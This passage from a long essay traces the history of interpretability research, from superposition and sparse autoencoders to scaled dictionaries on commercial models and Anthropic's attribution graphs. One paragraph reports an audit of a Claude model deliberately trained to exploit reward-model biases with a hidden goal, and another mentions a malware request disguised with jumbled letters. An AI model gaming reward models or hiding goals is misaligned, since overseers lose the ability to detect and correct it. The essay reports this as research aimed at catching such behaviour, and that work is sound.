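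Sharkey's team relied on the toy models paper only in part. They made their test data by mixing random directions, without training any of Anthropic's toy networks, and could have done so at any time after 2015. They also cited a textbook proof that minimizing an L1 penalty can recover the original features, and a 2022 result showing that autoencoders recover true features if their activity is sparse and never negative.

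The paper did change what people thought a dictionary was for. They had seen it as a useful way to display a model's representations, and they came to see it as a possible list of the parts that the model computes with. But Yun and colleagues had already described the method, used it and interpreted the results without the theory of superposition, and causal tests can show that a model uses a feature whether or not the theory is true. The theory is therefore better seen as a strong reason to pursue the method than as something the method depended on.

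The two papers of autumn 2023 appeared within weeks of each other, but the groups were in contact. Trenton Bricken had commented on a draft of Sharkey's post, and Cunningham commented on Bricken's paper. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team with concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was still treating dictionary learning as one of several options. Sharkey estimated that the post had sped up progress by between 0.1 and 4 months. Since people seldom underestimate their own influence, Anthropic would probably have settled on SAEs soon anyway. The close timing of the papers shows that several people were ready to use SAEs once they had read the same paper about superposition.

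### The attempt to build a model without superposition

Anthropic spent part of 2022 and 2023 on a different approach, which was to change the model so that its neurons would be easier to understand. In June 2022, three months before the toy models paper, it introduced an activation function called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. As *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* explains, it replaces the usual function with

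SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of all the neurons' sums in a layer. Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature uses one of them, with sums of (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU gives about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and the feature keeps most of its strength. If the feature is spread evenly over all four, with sums of (2, 2, 2, 2), SoLU gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter of the original. Training therefore favours features that have a neuron to themselves.

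*An architectural change in transformers* (2022) quotes an announcement that more neurons appeared to respond to understandable features under SoLU, with no loss of performance. But Bricken and colleagues later wrote that SoLU may have made some neurons clearer by making others even harder to interpret.

After the toy models paper, Anthropic's researchers trained models to activate as few neurons as possible, in some cases only one at a time. With only one neuron active, features can't overlap, so there is no superposition. The neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

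To see why, imagine a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. The text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss there. In the other three-quarters of cases, it must divide its guess among three tokens, so the average loss is

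¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, whether the neuron fires or not, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions because a yes-or-no signal carries the most information when both answers are equally likely. Here, that requires grouping the features in pairs, and the features in a pair don't need to be related.

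The result depends on the error measure. With squared error, which the 2022 toy models used, the two arrangements tie at 0.5. Jermyn and colleagues had found such ties in an earlier toy experiment, and took them as a sign that training could steer a network towards neurons with one meaning each. The ties did not carry over to more realistic tasks. Language models are trained on the logarithmic loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not give every neuron in a language model a single meaning. SAEs are trained on squared error, which does not create the same pressure to merge features.

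### Necessary learning or avoidable delay

This detour was arguably necessary, because somebody had to find out which approach would work. A model with clean neurons would have been better than a dictionary, because researchers could have read its weights directly, without reconstruction error. In December 2022 Sharkey's team also thought building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive", given how much SAEs for large models might cost. The failure of Anthropic's experiments then gave the field a good reason to put its effort into dictionaries.

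But the SAE work used nothing from the failed experiments. Sharkey's and Cunningham's teams trained their SAEs without knowing how those experiments would turn out. The four-feature example needs only a loss function that language models had used for years, so someone could have worked it out in an afternoon, though apparently nobody thought to until a trained model behaved strangely. Researchers could also pursue both approaches at once, as Anthropic partly did. A larger team would have lost less time to the failed approach.

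Other parts of the delay look harder to remove. Anthropic's researchers began their dictionary work on toy problems and on very simple networks that recognise handwritten digits. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, they said they had expected these networks to be easier than language models. They had no reliable measure of success and had to learn by trial that an SAE needs a great deal of data and that it helps to restart features that have stopped firing. Each round of this work depends on the results of the one before. Anthropic took about a year after the toy models paper to publish its results on a language model, and Cunningham's team took nine months after Sharkey's post, even with a working recipe.

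That year or so of work could have started in 2021. The method, public language models and adequate computers all existed, and Yun and colleagues had shown that the results were worth pursuing. GPT-4, which supplied many of the automated descriptions, was not released until 2023, but people could have rated a few hundred features by hand, as Jermyn did. If a safety-minded group had built on Yun's paper and added causal tests, results like those of autumn 2023 could probably have appeared in the first half of 2022, about eighteen months earlier. The most doubtful part of this estimate is the assumption that such a group would have persisted without the theory of superposition to encourage it.

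Size was a more concrete obstacle. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, since its encoder and decoder would each have 10,000 × 1,000,000 weights. Training it might cost more than training the original model. They were still optimistic, because much of the remaining work now looked like engineering, which large AI companies have plenty of experience with.

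## Scaling sparse autoencoders to commercial models, 2024

In October 2023, Anthropic's largest dictionary had 131,072 features and was trained on a one-layer model. By August 2024, three companies had trained dictionaries with a million or more features on far larger models. They already had a working method, so these ten months are a good test of how far money and staff can speed up interpretability research.

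### Thirty-four million features

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

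The largest run took too much compute to repeat with different settings, so the team had to choose them in advance. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. A given compute budget therefore allows either a large dictionary with brief training or a smaller one with longer training. The team trained many small SAEs and recorded which combination gave the lowest loss at each budget. The best numbers of features and steps both followed approximate power laws, which are straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. The team extended these lines to estimate good settings for budgets they had not tried. They had developed the method on a four-layer transformer and described it in the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

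One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even in photographs, though the SAE had trained only on text. To find out how such features affect Claude's behaviour, the team used steering, which fixes a feature's activity at a chosen value while the model runs. If the feature has direction d and current activity f, and the chosen value is c, steering changes the residual stream from x to

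x′ = x + (c − f) d

When the team fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activity, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of errors in code. Raising it made Claude report an error in correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made Claude predict the output of faulty code as if the error weren't there and, with a slightly different prompt, rewrite the code correctly.

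These experiments show that the features influence the model, but steering usually required setting them to values outside their range in ordinary text. The labels can also be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, and that the name fits only its strongest activations. Anthropic's examples partly support this, since the feature also activated more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions.

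Anthropic's researchers thought their dictionary was probably "orders of magnitude short" of containing all of Claude's features. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them. Common concepts were much more likely than rare ones to have their own feature. From this pattern, they estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. Finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

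### Keeping only the strongest activations

OpenAI published its results in June. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e (x − b_d))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

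If four features have values of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2, and k is 2, a TopK SAE keeps the 5 and the 3 unchanged and sets the others to zero. An L1 penalty would also have lowered the 5 and the 3. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets researchers choose how many features are active, instead of adjusting λ until the number looks right. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2, TopK gave more accurate reconstructions than L1 at the same sparsity, and the advantage grew with dictionary size. Anthropic later repeated the comparison and also found a significant benefit.

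TopK autoencoders dated from 2013, so anyone could have used them in the SAE work of 2022 and 2023. Anthropic tried a different penalty to avoid shrinkage. According to the February 2024 edition of its *Circuits Updates*, the new penalty improved the reconstructions but made the features much harder to interpret. The team could discover this only by training the SAEs and examining their features.

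OpenAI also showed that the usual measure of reconstruction can overstate an SAE's quality. The measure compares using the SAE's reconstruction with deleting the activations, and the GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2 percent. But deleting the residual stream ruins a model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues proposed measuring instead how much training compute a model would need to predict text equally well. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. The team also said that many of the GPT-4 features lacked a single clear meaning.

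### Hundreds of dictionaries at once

Google DeepMind trained SAEs at many places in its models. In August, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The SAEs covered every layer of the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion version. The release contained over 2,000 SAEs, counting copies with different levels of sparsity. The main 400 had more than 30 million features in total, though many probably overlapped.

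These SAEs used JumpReLU, which keeps a feature's activation only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary between tokens.

The project used more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Most of this work could run in parallel because no SAE depended on the results of another. An SAE with 131,000 features processed a batch of 4,096 examples in 45 milliseconds on eight chips, so 8 billion examples took about a day. If the other SAEs took about as long, training all 2,000 one after another would have taken more than five years. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google released a second suite in 2025 for the whole Gemma 3 family.

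### Moving the data

Training examples for an SAE need to be in random order, or the SAE may learn patterns that come only from their order. Shuffling is trivial for small datasets, but Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how it became a serious problem. The team first divided the shuffling among many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote its share of the shuffled data. By the time of the one-layer paper, they had 100 terabytes of activations, and each shuffle took days.

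In a blog post, Anthropic's team found a better way to shuffle the data. Each machine reads a different part of the data, shuffles it and deals it into 100 piles. The first piles from all the machines form the first hundredth of the final order, the second piles form the second hundredth, and so on. The machines then shuffle each hundredth separately, dealing it into piles again if it is too big for one machine's memory. With 100 gigabytes of memory per machine, the method needs two passes for 10 terabytes of data and three for 1,000 terabytes. Anthropic wrote that the problem was neither new nor cutting-edge, but the team had to solve many such problems quickly.

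DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or more than 20,000 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as rerunning the model once to regenerate them. Reading the data was a bottleneck because a single SAE could use more than a gigabyte per second, so the team built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several SAEs being trained.

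A large SAE is also too big for one chip. For a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions, an SAE with 16 million features would have about 320 billion weights. OpenAI split its largest SAE into 512 parts of about 32,000 features each. TopK made splitting harder, because the chips had to exchange their highest values to find the k highest overall. Gao and colleagues said a simple version of their software could be ten times slower than the version they used.

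Training steps must run in order, but each step can use more examples. OpenAI used 131,072 tokens per step, while earlier SAE work typically used 2,048 or 4,096. Training on 40 billion tokens therefore takes about 305,000 steps, instead of nearly 10 million at 4,096 tokens per step. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2, larger batches reached about the same final loss with suitable settings, so more chips could shorten even a single training run.

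### Features that never fire

Training adjusts a feature only through the examples on which it fires. If the sparsity penalty stops a feature from firing before training has given it a useful direction, the feature usually stays inactive and its share of the computing power is wasted. Researchers call such features dead, and in this work they counted one as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens.

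Results from small models were a poor guide to dead features in larger ones. Anthropic had found that "ghost grads", an artificial training signal for dead features, helped a great deal in one-layer models, but it made little difference in early tests on larger models. In April 2024 the team reported a new training method that left fewer than 1 percent of features dead. But on Claude, the share of dead features rose from about 2 percent in the smallest dictionary to 65 percent in the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million features working.

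Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features died without precautions. Their two main fixes were to start each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and to add a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct what the working ones had missed. Only 7 percent of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary were dead. Anthropic had also begun using the first fix at about the same time. Several laboratories could look for such fixes at once, but each had to train large SAEs before it could tell whether a fix still worked at that size.

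### Labels written by language models

A dictionary with millions of features is hard to use without descriptions of them. At five minutes each, describing Claude's 12 million working features would take people a million hours, or about 500 working years. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the automated descriptions that the SAE researchers later used. It appeared that May, two months after the release of GPT-4.

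Using language models to describe neurons and features depended on advances in AI capabilities, which came from outside interpretability research. In a summary reposted by AI Singapore (2024), OpenAI reported that descriptions of neurons scored better when a more capable model wrote them. Most still scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident. In 2024, Anthropic used Claude 3 Opus to describe features and to rate how well each description matched the text that activated the feature. The team said that models had become more accurate at this rating.

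The cost of describing features also fell. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the same rates, describing Claude's 12 million features would cost about $10,000 instead of $1.6 million.

Training and steering the SAEs didn't need automated labels, and many people can label features at the same time. Using language models to label features therefore saved a lot of labour but probably little serial time. Anthropic's 2023 test had shown that even a model with shuffled weights can score well on automated labels, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) recommends that researchers routinely make comparisons with randomised models.

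### Eight months, with nine people or twenty-six

| | Anthropic, October 2023 | Anthropic, May 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 | Google DeepMind, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2, three sizes |
| Features in the largest dictionary | 131,072 | 34 million | 16 million | 1 million |
| Listed authors | 25 | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Months after the one-layer paper | 0 | Between 7 and 8 | 8 | 10 |

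The three later papers list 45 people at three companies. The OpenAI team was about a third the size of Anthropic's and finished only weeks later, so adding people within this range doesn't seem to have saved much time. Author lists are a crude measure, though, since some people contribute far more than others, and the teams may have started at different times. DeepMind's researchers had begun before Anthropic published its results on Claude. In April, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of the team's two main goals.

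All three teams depended on components from the earlier SAE work. OpenAI took its baseline SAE and several training techniques from the one-layer paper, and adapted Anthropic's method for finding scaling laws. But no team needed another's results on a large model.

Much of the work at Anthropic happened in parallel. Adly Templeton split the SAE across chips, Jonathan Marcus built the new shuffling system, and Andy Jones wrote the tools for changing activations inside Claude. Hoagy Cunningham, who had led one of the independent SAE papers in 2023, checked that the method would work on Claude's residual stream. Once the SAEs were trained, different people looked for features related to code, geography, famous people and safety.

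The team needed activations before it could train an SAE, results from small SAEs before it could choose settings for the large one, and a trained dictionary before it could study the features. Anthropic also chose to delay some engineering, writing that it doesn't invest heavily in infrastructure for a research idea until the idea shows success, because many ideas fail. A richer programme could build the infrastructure earlier and accept that some would be wasted.

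Access to models caused little of the delay, since OpenAI's researchers had been able to use GPT-4 for more than a year. If experienced engineers and software had been ready in October 2023, the work might have taken four or five months instead of eight. This is a rough guess, based on single training runs taking days or weeks and much of the remaining time going into building and debugging systems. Such systems also make later work faster. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the company modified existing software to collect 3 billion activations from a trillion-parameter model in one night.

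The field was still small. In 2020 about ten researchers were working on circuits. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had "perhaps 50" full-time positions worldwide, including 17 on its own team. The team had hired ten people in 2023, so more than half of it was probably fairly new. By June it had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers. Such counts are scarce, and the estimate of 50 is now more than two years old.

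The results of scaling disappointed some researchers. In *EIS XIII* (2024), a critic who had published ten predictions about Anthropic's paper before its release wrote that the paper fell short of his expectations. A commenter on *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* thought that Anthropic had mostly applied existing techniques to a larger model, and that this had worked well but resolved none of the old challenges.

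More engineers alone could not solve several of the open problems Anthropic listed. Nobody had a known correct set of features to compare an SAE's features against, so lower loss did not necessarily mean better features. The team also suspected that large models spread some features over several layers, which an SAE trained at one point in the model can capture only in part. And an SAE that reconstructs the residual stream shows which features are present but not how the model computed them. To study that computation, the team wanted to train transcoders, sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer, but they did not yet know how to handle features spread over several layers.

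## Attribution graphs, 2025

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features caused other features and the model's output, with a weight on each link. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described how Anthropic draws these graphs. A companion paper, published the same day in March 2025, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model. The method combines sparse dictionaries, which supply the features, with the 2021 algebra for following information through a transformer. Two other groups had drawn similar graphs for much smaller models in 2024.

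### Imitating a layer

With one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, a researcher can see which features are present at each point. But the layer's thousands of neurons are nonlinear, so multiplying weights doesn't give the effect of one feature on another. A researcher could change a feature for Polish surnames in one sentence and see how a later feature responds. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this reveals little about other sentences, where English surnames might have the same effect.

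They trained transcoders instead. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes in what the MLP layer takes in and tries to produce what the layer produces. Its loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where ŷ is the transcoder's output and z lists the activity of its features. The few active features take the place of the layer's neurons, so features in different layers connect by simple addition. If feature i writes the direction dᵢ to the residual stream and a later feature j reads the direction eⱼ, then i adds

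zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to j's sum. The second factor comes from the weights and is the same for every text, while zᵢ depends on the prompt. If the second factor is 0.5 and feature i has an activity of 3, it adds 1.5.

Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, which its researchers had introduced in 2024. Each feature still reads from one layer, but it helps to imitate the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The imitation of layer L's output is therefore a sum over all the layers up to L:

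ŷ_L = W₁→L a₁ + W₂→L a₂ + … + W_L→L a_L

where a₁ lists the activities of the features that read from layer 1, and so on. This was the team's way of handling features that a model spreads over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1.

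The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it omits an interaction that may occur in the original model. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other.

### From a replacement model to a graph

The team trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features in total, and on an 18-layer research model. They then built a replacement model, which uses the transcoder's output in place of the original's MLP outputs. The research model's best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the team kept only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Reconstruction error was 21.7 percent for Claude's largest transcoder and 11.5 percent for the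 research model's.

Because half of the predictions differ, the team makes a corrected copy of the replacement model for each prompt it studies. At every layer and token, the copy adds back the transcoder's error as a fixed quantity called an error node. It also reuses the original model's attention weights and the factors that rescaled the original's residual stream. The copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but since the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

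Freezing these quantities makes the effects between features linear. The weight of the link from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activity and w(s→t) adds up every route between them, through the residual stream or through the OV matrices of attention heads. A feature's incoming links add up to the sum that determines whether it fires. Suppose a feature for Texas receives 4 from a feature for Dallas, 1.5 from one for the word "state" and −0.5 from an error node. Its sum is 5, and most of it comes from Dallas.

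Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is pruning. A program ignores the signs of a node's incoming links and scales them to add up to 1. In this example, Dallas supplies 4/6 of the Texas feature's input, or about 0.67. If the Texas feature supplies 0.3 of the input to a feature that makes "Austin" more likely, the path from Dallas through Texas to that feature has a strength of 0.67 × 0.3, or 0.2. If A is the table of all these shares, then

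A + A² + A³ + …

gives the total influence of every node on every other, because A² covers the paths with two links, A³ those with three, and so on. The program keeps the nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. This removes about nine nodes in ten, but a graph may still have hundreds.

Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so the team treated the three as one. They tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none could handle every case.

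Finally, researchers change features in the original model, usually by reversing the activity of a group of them, and check whether the effects match the graph. With attention frozen, a direct link between two features is almost certain to pass this test, so a match there is little evidence. The useful tests are whether the change also affects features further along and whether it alters the model's answer.

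### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the name of some capital more likely. The Texas group and the capital group then both activated features that make "Austin" more likely. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

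The team chose its labels and groups before running the interventions. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and led Claude to give the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led Claude to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so Claude must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. Some other swaps needed much stronger changes, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state.

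### Rhymes and sums

In one rhyming couplet that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the first line ended with "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. This surprised the team, who had expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing them at other tokens had no effect.

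The researchers also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the next line with that word in 70 percent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may have missed some features.

Claude also added 36 and 59 in an unexpected way. One set of features gave a rough total near 92, while another gave the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining these produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. Ameisen and colleagues tested the feature-based account by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. Claude answered 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same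 logic would predict. Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar mixture of rough and exact rules in other models by studying neurons.

Lindsey and colleagues said that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

### What the graphs miss

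The largest gap is in explaining attention. The method takes attention weights as given, so a graph can show what a head copied but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". Claude correctly continued with "Sally", but the graph showed only that the word came from the earlier "Sally". It omitted the match between the two "Aunts", which the 2021 work on induction heads had explained. Another prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with three options. The graph traced Claude's answer, "B", to a feature marking B as correct, but did not show how Claude arrived at 1945.

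A possible remedy is to explain each attention score in terms of pairs of features, one from the query token and one from the key token. With about 100 active features at each token, there are roughly 10,000 feature pairs per head for every pair of tokens.

Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation, because nobody can trace them back. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with jumbled letters, nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes. Some features are too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all of them.

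Tests of whether the graphs describe steps that the original model takes, called faithfulness, gave mixed results. For 20 prompts, the team removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly good. They also made the same small changes in the original model and in the corrected copy. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the difference grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of causes are less reliable than short ones.

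These gaps matter for anyone who wants to check a model for danger before releasing it. Lindsey and coauthors examined a version of Claude that colleagues had deliberately trained to please reward models by exploiting their known biases. Reward models score a model's answers during training, and one of their biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the Claude model answered chocolate. The graph contained a path through features for these biases, and suppressing those features changed the answer to vegetables. However, stronger paths to "chocolate" ran through ordinary recipe features, and the researchers already knew about the hidden goal. They warned that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence of safety, because their method would quite likely have missed the problem.

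### Similar graphs in 2024

A year before Anthropic's papers, Marks, Rager and colleagues traced connections between SAE features in Pythia-70M, a public model with 70 million parameters (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024). They trained SAEs at every layer, closely following Anthropic's recipe from October 2023. They then estimated each feature's importance from the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each activation changes. This takes a few runs of the model for all the features, whereas removing them one at a time would take a separate run for each.

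Marks and colleagues tested the method on grammar. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on such tasks, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. As Marks and colleagues acknowledged, this comparison makes the features look more effective than they were, because some of the nodes were error nodes, which contained everything an SAE had failed to reconstruct. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

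They also found a practical use for their circuits. They trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person then looked through its circuit and removed the features that seemed to concern gender. This raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 62 to 88 percent without anyone having to collect new examples.

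Dunefsky and colleagues followed in June with work on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They found the earlier features that contributed most to a chosen feature, then repeated the search from each of those, with attention frozen as in Anthropic's later method. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. They could also use the weights alone to work out what some features detect. The tokens with the strongest connections to one feature included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of eastern European surnames.

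Ameisen and colleagues wrote that their graphs used essentially the same core logic as this work. They added features that write to several layers, error nodes like those of Marks and colleagues, better pruning, and software for exploring the results. Lindsey and colleagues considered that software one of their most important advances on earlier research. With it, a trained person could usually understand a graph's overall picture within one or two hours.

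### Public tools and replications

Anthropic soon released its method as free software in a library called *circuit-tracer*, built by two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. The library computes and displays graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets users change features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used the interpretability site Neuronpedia to publish replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

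Other groups reduced the resources the method required. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library used to train a cross-layer transcoder for a billion-parameter model in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The transcoder scored similarly to the private versions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to automate the grouping of features, which Anthropic's team had done by hand.

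Several studies suggest that the cross-layer design is optional. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked for planning in the Qwen-3 family of open models using transcoders that each imitate a single layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders performed similarly in networks that recognise images. Both stayed close to the original network when they replaced only late layers, and did worse when they replaced every layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator at once, without error nodes. The resulting images kept the overall composition and style of the originals but lost fine textures and small objects.

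### Did anyone need the dictionaries?

In 2026, two papers challenged the reason for using transcoders. One of them, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied the attribution methods developed for transcoders to a model's own neurons. In some settings, the resulting circuits were as small and as faithful as those made from learned features.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders. Many of the features were copies of single neurons, meaning they read and wrote nearly the same directions as those neurons. These copies made up between 58 and 83 percent of all feature activity in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models. They also reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while the other features varied more.

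The pair also tried replacing the full layer with only its most active neurons for each token. This worked badly on its own, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. After the pair added one trained linear adjustment to each layer's output, the model's predictions came closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, although the layers' outputs were still less accurate. Much of what transcoders learn may therefore have little effect on what a model does.

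Transcoders did better with very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 76 percent of cases, while neurons almost never did. Few features copied neurons in early layers, and a neuron's weaker activations still mixed several meanings. Even so, it is striking that Piotrowski, who helped to build Anthropic's public library, found neurons so competitive. The field had largely given up on them after 2021.

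### What the method depended on

Anthropic's version of the method had a component dependence on sparse dictionary learning, because it used the transcoder's features as the graph's nodes. The results from 2026 suggest that this component had a partial substitute. Ameisen and colleagues had already written that raw neurons could replace the transcoder and still produce useful insights. A graph made of neurons would probably have been hard to read in early layers and would have missed many specific concepts, but researchers could have drawn one without an SAE.

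Attribution graphs also use the 2021 algebra, which treats attention as frozen and separates OV from QK. Without these two steps, the weight of a link between features at different tokens would have no fixed meaning. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that the 2021 paper had already discussed extending its approach to MLP layers in essentially the way they did. But the algebra is only a few lines long, others could have derived it, and Marks and colleagues estimated their links from gradients without it. It also caused little delay, since it had been available for more than three years when Anthropic's researchers used it.

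Attribution graphs and the work they built on did not depend on first applying SAEs to commercial models. Marks and colleagues published two months before Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet, using a model thousands of times smaller than a commercial one. Dunefsky and colleagues published their work on transcoders a few weeks after those results, but two other groups had proposed transcoders before them. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated every step of their method on the 18-layer research model.

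The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku benefited from the earlier scaling work. Its largest transcoder was trained on about 16 billion tokens, stored and shuffled much as they had been for the SAEs. Several people who had built the earlier systems also worked on this project. They could have developed the same systems for transcoders directly, so the project depended more on the software and experience than on the earlier dictionaries.

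Computing power was not a major obstacle for smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a model with 2 billion parameters takes about 210 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. They estimated about 3,800 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features and a model with 9 billion parameters, or roughly two and a half days on 64 processors.

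Anthropic published its one-layer SAE paper in October 2023 and its attribution graphs seventeen months later. A team that had gone straight from one to the other could perhaps have had graphs of a medium-sized model by the autumn of 2024, about six months early. It would still have had to train transcoders, discover that chains of repeated features made the graphs hard to read, and develop cross-layer transcoders in response. Graphs built from neurons could have come much sooner, possibly in 2022, since they needed only the algebra and an open model. That date assumes someone would have persisted with neurons when nearly everyone in the field believed they were the wrong units to study.

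## Interpretability results that did not depend on the chain

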